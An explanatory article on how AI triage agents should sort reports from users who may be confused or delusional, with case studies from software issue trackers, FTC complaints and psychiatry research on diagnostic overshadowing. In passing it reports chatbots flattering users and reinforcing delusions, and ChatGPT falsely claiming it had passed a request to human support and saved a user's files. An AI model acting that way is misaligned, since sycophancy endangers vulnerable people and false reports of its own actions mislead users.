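# How AI triage agents should handle reports from users who may be confused or delusional

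## What triage agents do and why unusual reports are hard to sort

A triage agent is an AI system that reads incoming reports and decides whether to close, answer, investigate or pass on each one. A report is any message in which someone says something is wrong, such as a bug report to a software project, a complaint to a bank, a support ticket or a flag on a post. Organisations used to sort reports by hand. Language models now let them read every message within seconds, but also let anyone write a long complaint with little effort.

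Some people who send reports are confused or delusional, or seem so in writing, and some of what they report is real. An agent that treats strange reports as worthless will close these, but sending every strange report to a person will overwhelm the staff whose time the agent should save.

### The path of a report

One unusually well documented example comes from Next.js, a framework for building websites that Vercel maintains. In *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month*, Hernanz (2026) describes an agent the company built to work through a backlog of 2,244 open reports, with about 36 new ones arriving each week.

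When a user reports that the software crashes, the agent opens an isolated computing environment, reads the whole conversation under the report and checks whether Vercel still supports the version in question. It then searches related reports, past code changes, release notes and documentation, and finds any duplicates in the process. If the answer is still unclear, it tries to reproduce the crash on the reporter's version, the latest stable release and the newest test build. Finally, it looks for evidence against its own conclusion. It produces a short record with a reason for closing the report, the evidence and a confidence score. In the published example, the reason is "fixed" and the score is 86 out of 100. The agent does not recommend closing a report only because it failed to reproduce the crash.

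At first the maintainers read each record and closed the reports themselves. They now let the agents finish the clearest cases, up to 25 a week. When the score is 80 or higher, a second agent looks for reasons to keep the report open. If it finds none, it writes the reply and a script closes the report. High-priority findings go to the maintainers' chat channel. This is the project's form of escalation, which means passing a report to a human with the authority and skill to act on it.

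Of the 1,462 reports closed by early September 2026, the agent classed 37% as already fixed, 19% as duplicates and 16% as complaints about expected behaviour. Reporters can ask for reopening within 14 days, and only three reports had been reopened. Hernanz takes this as a sign that most of the decisions were right. It probably is when the reporters are software developers, although the figure counts only people who noticed the closure and objected in time. An older rule at the same project closed reports after two years of inactivity (later 18 months), including some that the maintainers should have kept.

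The duplicate check can also repeatedly close reports of a bug that hasn't been fixed. *Claude Code Issue Tracker* (azkore, 2026) describes this loop on the public tracker for Anthropic's coding tool, which receives about 2,000 reports a week. One bot matches a new report to an older one, another closes the new report three days later unless the user objects, and a third locks it after a further week. The bug is still there, so the user files another report, and the first bot matches it to the locked one. This analysis deserves some caution because a pseudonymous user had an AI model write it from public activity alone. But a note on a code change by Anthropic records a related fault, since repaired, in which a clean-up script closed reports even after users replied to its warning.

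### Who uses triage agents

Software projects have gone furthest in letting agents act alone. In July 2026, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, released controls for agents that label, assign and close reports (GitHub, 2026). The agent rates its confidence in each action. By default, high-confidence changes take effect at once and the others wait for a person. Argo CD's *GitHub Agentics issue triage* describes an agent that can comment on reports and close duplicates. *Meet the Issue Squad*, from the software company Elastic, describes seven agents that carry a report from filing to closure.

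Customer support desks are the largest users of triage agents by volume. Salesforce's *State of Service* draws on a spring 2026 survey of 3,075 service professionals, and Digital Applied (2026) reports Salesforce's adoption figure as 66% of service organisations, up from 39% a year earlier. Fin, which like Salesforce sells support agents, says its agents resolve about 76% of support volume without a human, though Digital Applied (2026) notes that nobody has audited this figure. There is little doubt that use is growing, but vendors' figures for "resolved" cases may well include people who gave up.

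Complaints bodies are more careful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AI Transparency Statement* allows staff at Australia's federal complaints office to use AI summaries to choose a team for a complaint and rank its urgency, but never to decide what to do about it. The NDIS Commission, the country's disability regulator, limits its language models to annotating complaints and other documents, and EWOSA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* reserves final decisions for staff at South Australia's energy and water ombudsman. Sorting affects outcomes more than these rules imply, because a complaint is ranked as less urgent if its summary leaves out the one alarming sentence. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) similarly warns that rigid or opaque algorithms at the firms it oversees may filter out customers with complex or unusual vulnerabilities.

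Online platforms also triage flagged content. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a pipeline that sends conversations to a small team of human reviewers when a user plans to harm others. The reviewers can ban accounts. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the few people at OpenAI who reviewed ChatGPT messages could not keep up with the disturbing ones.

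### Two kinds of error, and two words that need care

A false dismissal occurs when an agent closes a report that described a real problem or came from a person who needed help. An agent can therefore make this error even when it is right that the software works. A false escalation occurs when an agent sends a human a report that didn't need human attention. At a given level of skill, an agent that makes fewer errors of one kind will generally make more of the other.

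How often a triage agent closes a real report or accepts a false one depends heavily on the base rate, the share of incoming reports that describe a real problem. If 50 reports in 1,000 are real, an agent that closes everything is right 95% of the time but misses every real problem. Base rates vary widely between inboxes. Gön, Dinç and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports* that developers of Eclipse, a long-running programming tool, classed only about 22% of 121,855 bug reports as invalid. The maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl, by contrast, faced a flood of worthless AI-written reports. The labels behind such figures are also unreliable. Gön and colleagues cite an analysis of 7,000 reports from five projects in which a third of the reports filed as bugs turned out to be something else.

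A confused person loses track of the order of events, which company they are writing to, or what they have already said. Confusion can pass within the hour, and a question asked patiently often clears it up. A delusion is a fixed belief that a person holds despite strong evidence against it and that their culture does not share. Delusions are common in psychosis. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* quotes a patient organisation that describes psychosis as altered thinking, beliefs, emotions and perception. Delusions also occur in mania, a state of high energy, grandiose ideas and little need for sleep.

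A single message rarely contains enough information to tell whether a belief meets the definition of a delusion. It doesn't show whether the belief is fixed, what evidence the writer has already seen, or what the people around the writer believe. A triage agent can therefore note that a message looks delusional, but it can't make a diagnosis.

### Four combinations, and why one score cannot separate them

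Whether a report is true and whether its author is well are separate questions. Suppose a bank receives these complaints:

| | The report is true | The report is untrue |
|---|---|---|
| **The reporter is well** | A customer writes that the bank took a payment twice. The ledger shows two debits. She needs a refund. | A customer sends the same message. The second "payment" is a temporary hold that will lapse. She needs an explanation. |
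| **The reporter is unwell** | A man writes that agents in the bank's walls read his thoughts and take £40 from him every Friday. A subscription he cancelled still takes £40 every Friday. He needs a refund, and perhaps help. | A man sends the same letter. The ledger shows no Friday payments. There is nothing to refund, and he may need help. |

Suppose the bank's agent reads each message, gives it a "noise" score between 0 and 1, and closes everything above 0.8. The two letters about the walls are identical, so a score based only on the text must be the same for both. If that score is 0.9, the agent closes both letters, and the bank keeps one man's money and ignores two people who may be ill. If the bank raises the threshold to 0.95, both letters reach a clerk, along with many other messages. Whether either man is owed a refund depends on his account records, which the score doesn't use, so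 no threshold can separate the man who is losing £40 a week from the man who is not.

The merging causes problems even when every reporter is well. Gön and colleagues divide invalid bug reports into seven groups by cause, including faulty configuration, an outdated version, a fault in someone else's software and a request for a new feature. They argue that each group may need its own response. For example, a user with an outdated version needs to upgrade, while a user affected by a fault in other software needs to be told where the fault is. They also note that an invalid report may still point to a weakness in the product. Sorting reports by cause is also difficult. Their best system scored 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and scores for the outdated-version group ranged from 0.00 to 0.29.

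Some deployed rules have a category that would almost automatically include the letter about the walls. ClawSweeper, a bot for the OpenClaw project, may close a report when its content is inconsistent and can't be acted on, according to BestHub's *AI‑Powered Bot ClawSweeper Closes 4,000 OpenClaw Issues in One Day*.

A report can make false claims and still point to a real fault. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) recounts that in March 2025 OpenAI's leaders received an influx of puzzling emails from people who wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. The explanations were presumably worthless, but the emails were an early sign that recent updates had made the chatbot flatter its users and endorse their ideas. Sam Altman, the chief executive, forwarded the messages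 and asked for an investigation. Each email looks like noise on its own, so an agent that closed them one at a time could easily have hidden the pattern.

### Who else writes in ways that look confused

Illness of this kind is one of several reasons a message may be disordered, and dementia is another. Kim, Obermeyer and Wiley (2024), in *Written discourse in diagnosis for acquired neurogenic communication disorders*, reviewed 19 studies and found that people with Alzheimer's disease put less information into their writing than healthy people do, and that the gap grows over time. *A longitudinal multi-modal dataset for dementia monitoring and diagnosis* lists abrupt changes of topic, empty phrases and irrelevant remarks among the signs of dementia in conversation. Most of the writing samples came from tasks such as describing a picture, so we can only guess how far the findings apply to complaints.

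People with dementia have access to written channels. In *Patient Portal Use Among Older Adults With Dementia Diagnosis*, a study of 49,382 older patients, 71.2% of those with a diagnosis had registered for their health system's online portal, compared with 71.5% of those without one. Someone else often writes for them. *Patient Portal Messaging in the Context of Dementia* (Wec, Nothelle and colleagues, 2023) examined 100 message threads sent to doctors in the year after a diagnosis and found that patients had started 11 and care partners 89. A muddled message from the patient may therefore be the only one that a relative hasn't edited.

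Researchers have studied fear and youth less in this context, but the Australian standard on complaint handling lists age, literacy, trauma and stress among the sources of vulnerability. A frightened person may start with the worst moment and never mention the product, and a child may not know the name of the broken item.

The most direct evidence is about second-language writers. The standard's wording comes from *Utilising Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to assist complainants* (Armstrong, Kulczynski and colleagues, 2025). The paper also reports an exploratory study in which complaint handlers read complaints by second-language writers, some of them reworked by AI. The handlers found the reworked versions easier to understand, but rated both kinds about equally legitimate and complete. So human readers can, at least in an experiment, judge a complaint separately from the quality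 of its English. However, they still expected native speakers' complaints to be resolved more quickly.

People in the newest group repeat what a chatbot told them. The Financial Ombudsman Service has received AI-written submissions that are incoherent or cite laws and past decisions that do not exist. From a small early sample, it estimates that AI contributed to as many as 35% of the responses to its initial assessments. These complainants may be well and may have a sound grievance even if the law they cite is invented. Others have come to believe something false. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusions. ChatGPT told Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter, that his mathematical formula would break the internet, and advised him to alert national security agencies.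 He later wrote to OpenAI. A chatbot can thus supply both the belief and the instruction to report it, in fluent, orderly prose that a filter for confused writing would let through.

A customer's history may not help either. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, describes a study at one large medical centre where 61% of such cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis, most of whom presumably had no earlier diagnosis.

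### How common the signs are

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people.

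OpenAI called this an initial analysis, warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure, and said the estimates might change significantly. Because these events are so rare, small differences in method change the estimates a lot. The company compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A detector that caught 99% of the 560,000 and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 554,000 people correctly and 8 million by mistake, so roughly one flagged user in fifteen would show the signs.

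Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI's figure may understate the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. Being prone to delusional thinking is a much broader category than having an emergency in a given week, so the two numbers do not contradict each other. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, on AI companies' tendency to publish material that reflects well on them. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), concentrates on suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It describes such cases as uncommon and gives no new figure for psychosis or mania.

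All of these figures describe people chatting with ChatGPT, and the share among reports to a help desk could be higher or lower. People write to a help desk because they believe something is wrong, which may draw in more of those who feel persecuted, and one distressed person can send forty reports in a week. But many people in a crisis will confide in a chatbot and never contact a company. An organisation that wants its own figure would need trained people to read a random sample of its reports.

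## Judging the claim apart from the person who makes it

The letter about agents in the bank's walls defeats a single score because it joins a false theory to a payment that a clerk could look up. A triage agent does better if it takes such a letter apart before judging any of it. Most reports contain four kinds of material:

- the observation, which is what the reporter says happened, such as what appeared on a screen or left an account, and when
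- the explanation, which is the cause the reporter gives for it
- the request, which is what the reporter wants someone to do
- signs about the reporter's state, such as terror, lost sleep, sentences that lose their thread or a mention of stopping medication

The agent then checks the observation against records. It treats the explanation as a guess, which can be wrong even when the observation is right. It asks whether the organisation would owe the reporter the requested remedy if the observation were true. It uses any signs of illness to help decide whether the person may need help and how to reply. If the agent can check the observation, it should not lower the observation's rating because the explanation is false or the person shows signs of illness.

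One way to enforce this is to have the agent work in two passes. In the first, it copies the four parts into separate fields, keeping the reporter's own words for dates, amounts and error messages. In the second, it judges the observation using only that field and the organisation's records, because typos and tone alone can shift a language model's judgment. The copying is the weak point, because the second pass can't recover a detail that the first one dropped.

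Psychiatry has a similar distinction. *Threats to epistemic agency in young people with unusual experiences and beliefs* argues that a doctor can engage with a patient's account of an experience without endorsing the patient's beliefs about it.

### An invented example: the app that reads thoughts

Suppose a woman writes to the makers of a calendar app: "Your app is reading my thoughts. On Tuesday it showed my hospital appointment and I have told NOBODY about it. Make it stop and tell me who else knows. I haven't slept since." Her message describes an ordinary fault in the app.

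| Part | In her message | What the agent does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | On Tuesday the app showed a hospital appointment that she had told nobody about. | Looks up what the app displayed on Tuesday and where the entry came from. |
| Explanation | The app reads her thoughts. | Rejects it, and keeps the report open. |
| Request | Make it stop, and tell her who else knows. | Treats both halves as reasonable if the entry is there. |
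| Signs about her state | She believes an app reads her mind, and she has not slept since Tuesday. | Notes possible illness, which affects the reply and whether a person should read the message. |

The lookup could show that the hospital emailed her a confirmation, her mail program turned the email into a calendar entry, and the entry landed in a calendar she had shared with her former husband two years earlier. In that case, she was right that she had told nobody about the appointment, but the app displayed it and her former husband can see it too. This would answer her question about who else knows, and it would reveal a privacy fault that may expose the medical appointments of every customer with an old shared calendar. An agent that closed the report because apps can't read minds would have missed both the answer and the fault.

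The lookup could also find no such entry on Tuesday, or an entry that she typed herself and forgot. In either case the company has no leak to fix, though she may still need help. Separating the claim from the explanation only keeps the agent from judging the claim by the explanation. The agent doesn't have to assume that an odd report hides a real fault.

Observation and explanation can be hard to separate. If she had written "the app knew about my appointment", the word "knew" would contain her theory, and the agent would have to reduce the sentence to what she could have seen, which is that the app displayed the appointment. Her statement that she told nobody is an observation about her own conduct, but she wrongly infers from it that no computer could have held the information.

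### Right about the fault, unproven about the motive

Healthy people also give doubtful explanations for real faults. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had worsened. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that by late August developers were sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some speculated that Anthropic was throttling the models or had quietly changed them.

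In September the company published an engineering postmortem, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises. A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted some output from the Opus models between 25 and 28 August, and from Sonnet 4 between 25 August and 2 September. A hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for the chips, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

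Anthropic's internal checks did not catch these faults at first. Each produced different symptoms on different hardware at different rates, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause. The Decoder reports that engineers identified the problems only after many user reports. The company denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

The same thing happened again the next spring, this time mainly with Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes:

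| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | The tool seemed less intelligent to users |
| A bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code, with a 3% drop on one test |

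Anthropic began investigating reports in early March, but at first found them hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. Neither staff use of the tool nor the company's tests reproduced the problems. The deletion bug had passed human and automated code review, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, so engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. The company believes this bug also explains separate complaints about usage allowances running out too fast. An agent that sorted reports by topic would probably have filed those under billing, away from the complaints about forgetfulness. The engineers eventually found the faults through users who sent specific, reproducible examples.

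The users' claim that Anthropic acted deliberately is harder to assess. Nine days before the postmortem, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, described widespread speculation that the company was degrading Claude because it lacked computing power. Anthropic denied this, as it had in 2025, but it had the most to lose from the accusation, so its denials are weak evidence. The users were also partly right, since Anthropic did lower the default effort on purpose. It announced the change in a pop-up, citing long delays and heavy token use.

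One of the most detailed complaints was an analysis that appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. She found that between late February and early March, Claude went from reading several files before making a change to editing almost immediately, and she linked this to shallower reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had hidden Claude's full reasoning without reducing it. The shift began before the earliest of the three changes in the postmortem, so the postmortem may not explain everything she measured.

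An agent could easily have dismissed the claim "you are throttling us to save money" as a conspiracy theory and closed the report. The engineers repaired all six faults without determining anyone's motive.

### What people told the Federal Trade Commission

The same mixture appears in complaints that are much more alarming to read. By August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had received 200 complaints about ChatGPT. At least seven alleged that the chatbot had caused delusions or similar harm, some of them filed by relatives. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* prints several complaints from a batch of 93 covering one year. The agency had removed identifying details, so the reporters could not verify the complaints.

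One complaint came from a mother in Utah, who wrote that her son was having a delusional breakdown and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication and telling him his parents were dangerous. She could not find a phone number for the company. The signs of illness in her complaint are her son's, not hers, and a filter that searched for words such as "delusional" would confuse the two. An agent that separates a report's claims from its signs of illness therefore has to record who shows those signs.

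A user in Pennsylvania with a chronic illness wrote that over three days in April 2025, ChatGPT had promised that it had passed a request to human support, was contacting the staff every hour and had saved the user's writing. The user said that no human had heard from it and that the files came back mostly blank or rewritten. The user believed the chatbot had knowingly repeated past trauma because its makers had programmed it to put the brand first. That explanation is very doubtful, but the conversation log would show whether ChatGPT made the promises, and the support queue would show whether any request arrived.

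Raw complaints that FedScoop published are even more mixed. Some people wrote about triple charges or subscriptions they couldn't cancel, and one objected that search engines could index shared conversations. Others alleged crimes. One person claimed that OpenAI and Anthropic had promised a $500,000 salary and a share of the company, and had then run experiments on the person's mind and metabolism. Near the end of the complaint, the person wrote that messages about this to OpenAI's legal address and bug-report channels had been blocked or ignored. The experiments are almost certainly imaginary, but the messages could well have been ignored, and a clerk could check that in minutes.

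Another subscriber accidentally deleted an account and asked for the data back the same day. OpenAI refused, and the subscriber suspected retaliation for having uncovered unethical practices. Apart from that suspicion, the subscriber had a sensible question about data retention. Support staff had said the data were gone, but the subscriber understood that a court had ordered the company to keep all user data.

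Several complainants offer ChatGPT's statements admitting the theft as proof. One wrote that three versions of the model had independently confirmed the theft of his or her ideas. An agent should separate observation from inference here too. It can check the log to confirm that the chatbot produced the statement, which may point to a real fault in how the model answers distressed people. But the statement is very weak evidence of theft, because chatbots readily agree with users who press them.

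A request for help can be the most important part of such a message. A user in North Carolina accused the company of stealing a "soulprint" and more than 240 inventions, and demanded injunctions and money. The complaint ends with a plea for help from someone who feels very alone. An agent that judged only the claim of theft would close the report and miss the plea.

### How doctors miss illness in psychiatric patients

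In medicine, this kind of error is called diagnostic overshadowing, which means attributing a person's physical symptoms to a known mental illness and so missing their real cause. Hallyburton (2022), in *Diagnostic overshadowing*, reviewed 25 publications and traced the term to the early 1980s, when researchers used it for psychological problems that clinicians had blamed on intellectual disability. She links it to two better-known habits of thought. Anchoring means sticking to a first impression despite contrary information, and premature closure means ending the investigation once a diagnosis has been made.

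The most useful account for triage is *Diagnostic Overshadowing and Other Challenges Involved in the Diagnostic Process of Patients* by Shefer, Henderson and colleagues (2014), who interviewed 39 doctors and nurses working in or with the emergency departments of four London hospitals. Of these, 77% recalled at least one case in which a psychiatric disorder had led to a wrong diagnosis or a delay. Two patients had died after refusing examination, when staff had not assessed their mental capacity to refuse. Five others had suffered permanent damage.

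One patient complained that his legs were attacking him. Staff did not take this seriously at first, but a thorough examination found poor blood flow to his legs, which made walking painful. His explanation was delusional, but he had described the symptom fairly well. Another man screamed in pain, and staff thought he was psychotic until a psychiatric nurse with general training looked at his foot and found it was badly broken.

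People who report often are at particular risk of being dismissed. Clinicians in the study knew the story of the boy who cried wolf, but thought it unrealistic to expect the same alertness on a fiftieth visit as on a first. One man had come more than fifty times in a year, always drunk and asking for strong painkillers. When a staff member finally spent time with him, they learned that he had sciatica, a nerve pain that runs down the leg, and was drinking to dull it. After treatment he came far less often. A support desk could make the same mistake by discounting its most persistent users, who may keep writing because nobody has fixed the fault.

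The study also contains evidence for the other side. When psychiatric staff sent patients back for more physical tests, the tests usually found nothing. Clinicians recalled eleven cases in which the tests did find something, including liver failure and a brain infection. Emergency doctors were more willing to run another test when colleagues named the test and the reason for it. One said that when colleagues asked whether he had "done bloods", he replied "Looking for what?" Seventeen of the 39 clinicians did not believe that mentally ill patients ran a higher risk of misdiagnosis in their hospital. These are recollections from people who volunteered for an interview, so they show how the error happens but not how often.

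Patients describe the same problem. For *Although I’m mentally ill*, Schäfer, Mües and colleagues (2026) interviewed 85 patients, carers and professionals in Austria, Greece, Poland and Spain. In all four countries, they heard that health workers did not take mentally ill people seriously. They distinguish overshadowing, which happens within a clinical decision, from stigma, which is a wider social contempt. The distinction matters for software because a triage agent can make the overshadowing error without contempt for anyone, by treating one striking feature of a message as the explanation for everything else in it.

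### True beliefs that sounded like delusions

Sometimes the explanation is also true, unlike in the cases above. In the early 1970s Martha Mitchell, who was married to the US Attorney General, said that White House officials were engaged in illegal activities, and people attributed her claims to mental illness. She also said that a guard had kept her in a California hotel to stop her from calling reporters. The Watergate scandal confirmed her claims about the White House, and in 1975 James McCord, one of the Watergate burglars, confirmed her story about the hotel. The psychologist Brendan Maher later coined the term "Martha Mitchell effect" for the mistake of diagnosing a delusion in someone who is describing real events. It happens when a clinician finds a story improbable and does not or cannot check it.

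*Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (Crichton, Carel and Kidd, 2017) gives the example of a young man on a ward in Munich who said, truthfully, that he was related to the Soviet leader of the day. The consultant took this for a grandiose delusion and counted it as evidence of psychosis.

The mistake can last for years. *When Delusion Becomes Reality* (Parsapoor and Sayyah, 2026) describes a 42-year-old woman in Iran who was certain that her husband was unfaithful. Over six years, several psychiatrists treated her for delusional jealousy, first with three antipsychotic drugs in turn and then with electroconvulsive therapy. After the first electroconvulsive session, her husband confessed to a relationship of more than five years and a secret second marriage. The psychiatrists had checked her claim by asking him. A triage agent repeats their method if it asks the accused department whether the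 accusation is true and treats the denial as a finding.

Parsapoor and Sayyah think a belief can be true and still be delusional, if the person reached it by reading far too much into small clues and no argument could change their mind. They do not conclude that the woman was simply well, and the dates support some caution. She had believed in the affair for four years before her six years of treatment began, so if it had lasted only a little over five years, she was convinced of it before it started.

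### Whether a reporter's reliability should count

Several of these people experienced what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice. *Understanding epistemic injustice among individuals with psychotic experiences* quotes her definition, which is that testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker's word too little credibility. In one of her examples, a white police officer stops a Black driver and, out of racial prejudice, does not believe that the driver owns the car. Crichton, Carel and Kidd argue that psychiatric patients are especially exposed to this because stereotypes about mental illness are strong and doctors learn to trust test results over what patients tell them.

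A serious objection is that a reporter's reliability is evidence. An agent that gave equal weight to a careful engineer and to someone who has sent thirty false alarms would ignore useful evidence. Fricker's concept allows for this, because discounting what someone says is an injustice only when the discount is unjustified. Crichton and colleagues note that a known liar lacks credibility for a good reason, and *Antipsychotic Discontinuation through the Lens of Epistemic Injustice* accepts that delusions can make a person's testimony untrustworthy.

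The objection is right, but how much it matters depends on what else the agent can find out. Suppose one in ten complaints of a certain kind describes a real fault, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that a reliable reporter is nine times as likely to send the complaint when the fault exists as when it does not, while an unreliable reporter is only 1.5 times as likely. Multiplying the odds by these ratios gives a 50% chance of a real fault for the reliable reporter and about 14% for the unreliable one. If the complaint concerns an unrecorded conversation, the agent has nothing else to go on and can reasonably treat the two reports differently.

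Now suppose the agent can check a log that shows the fault in 99% of the cases where it exists and in 1% of the cases where it does not. If the log shows the fault, the probability that it exists rises to 99% for the reliable reporter and 94% for the unreliable one. If the log is clean, the probability falls to 1% and 0.2%. The estimates for the two reporters were 36 percentage points apart before the check and are at most about five points apart after it, so they now depend almost entirely on the log.

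A weak check does less to narrow the gap between how likely a reliable reporter and an unreliable one are to be right. If only half of real faults appear in the log, a clean log still leaves a 34% chance that the reliable reporter's fault is real and an 8% chance that the unreliable reporter's is. Anthropic's tests in March 2026 seem to have been weak in this way, since they failed to reproduce real faults. An agent that relies on a weak check should therefore not treat a clean result as conclusive, especially when many apparently reliable people report the same thing.

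When an agent has to rely on a reporter's word, it should ask how accurate that person has been about this kind of thing. Thirty false alarms about the same feature are a record of error on that subject, but a diagnosis or a strange prose style is not. A man with fixed beliefs about his neighbours may be exact about his bank balance. Crichton and colleagues make a similar point about dementia, where the stereotype of severe and general impairment is hardly ever accurate, except perhaps in the final stage. Often the agent will have no record of the person's accuracy, and then it has little basis for discounting what they say.

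### Why a delusion detector would not help much

An organisation might still want a shortcut, in the form of a classifier that flags messages from people who seem delusional so that the agent can discount them. Two numbers describe how good such a classifier is. Its sensitivity is the share of delusional writers it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else it leaves alone. The chance that a flag is right also depends on prevalence, the share of writers who are delusional in the first place:

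chance that a flag is right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be very good for a judgment made from text. If OpenAI's figure of 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania holds, 700 of every million writers would show such signs, and the detector would flag 665 of them. It would also flag 5% of the other 999,300, which is 49,965 people. Only about 1.3% of the 50,630 flags would be correct. An agent that discounted every flagged message would discount messages from about 75 people without such signs for each person who had them.

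Prevalence may well be higher among reports, since feeling persecuted is a reason to complain. In the Federal Trade Commission complaints, the rate was seven in 200, or 3.5%, which is fifty times OpenAI's figure. The comparison is loose because those seven people alleged that a product had caused delusions or similar harm, some were writing about a relative, and all were writing to a regulator rather than a help desk. At 3.5%, about 41% of the same detector's flags would be correct, and at 5%, half would be.

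Specificity would probably fall too. People who write to a complaints desk are often upset, and some have dementia or are writing in a second language, so more of their messages would resemble the ones the detector is meant to flag. If specificity dropped to 90% and prevalence were 3.5%, only about 26% of flags would be correct.

Even a perfect detector of delusions would not show whether a report is true. It would identify the man who believed his legs were attacking him as delusional, but it would not show whether the blood flow in his legs was normal. Its output belongs with the signs about the reporter's state, where a correct flag might help someone who is ill and a false one takes a few minutes of a person's time.

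A flag can do more harm if the organisation stores it on the customer's account. *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry* argues that people with a psychiatric history will find it hard to challenge what software infers about their mental state, because others give the data more weight than their own word. A psychiatrist in the London study described a patient with recurring abdominal pain whom hospital staff had labelled in a similar way. Every time he came in, staff began presenting his case to one another with "He is a known schizophrenic", and he feared that they would overlook his physical health because of it.

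## How wording and tone change a language model's judgment

Most of the evidence on this question comes from medicine, where researchers can change only how a patient describes the same symptoms and see whether a language model's advice changes. This resembles triaging complaints and bug reports, since the model reads one person's account of a problem and decides how much attention it deserves. However, a company can often check its own records, while a medical model usually has only the message, so wording probably matters most for an agent that judges reports without looking anything up.

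### Typos, extra spaces and dramatic language

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered patients' messages in nine ways without changing the medical facts. The messages came from 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions on Reddit. The researchers gave each version to four models: GPT-4, a large and a small version of Meta's Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine. They recorded whether each response said the patient should manage at home, whether it said to visit a clinician, and whether it said to have a test or referral.

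Several of the changes imitated the writing of particular groups of patients. Typos and extra spaces represented people with limited English or little technical skill. Hedges such as "sort of" and "maybe" represented people with health anxiety, and exclamations and words like "really" represented people with a dramatic manner.

A language model may answer the same message differently each time, so the researchers compared the effect of each change with the variation from repeating the original message. The table gives the increase over that variation, in percentage points, for the question about managing at home.

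| Change to the message | Advice changed in either direction | Advice changed to staying at home | Wrong advice to stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
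| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column can exceed the one before it because the researchers had clinicians' answers for only some of the messages. All the figures are statistically significant except the 1.0 for typos.

Gourabathina and colleagues found that advice to stay at home increased by about 5%, and wrong advice to do so by about 4%. The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a 7 to 9% increase in suggestions to manage at home, but in the paper that range is how often the advice changed in either direction.

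The models' overall accuracy did not change, presumably because they made fewer errors of the opposite kind. An organisation that tracked only its agent's accuracy would miss the effect.

After most of the changes, the models wrongly advised women against seeing a clinician more often than they did men. With extra spaces, they made about 7% more errors for women. The gap persisted when the researchers removed every mention of gender and sorted patients by the gender each model guessed.

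These models are now old, and a small Llama model both rewrote the tone of the messages and extracted the answers. The researchers claim only that the advice is unstable, and do not predict that a given change will always shift it in the same direction.

A follow-up, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), compared models with 36 medical students, who judged 800 versions of medical cases. Changes in gender and style affected the models' decisions more than the students'. Overall, the models recommended managing at home much less often than the students did. So a model can send too many cases to a doctor on average and still wrongly turn away patients who write in an unusual way.

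### Words of doubt

Nobody appears to have repeated the nine-change experiment on 2026 models. The closest recent work is *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested how nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, respond to the wording of doctors' notes. In one version of a note, a patient "still has 10/10 pain". In another, with identical vital signs and laboratory results, he "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'".

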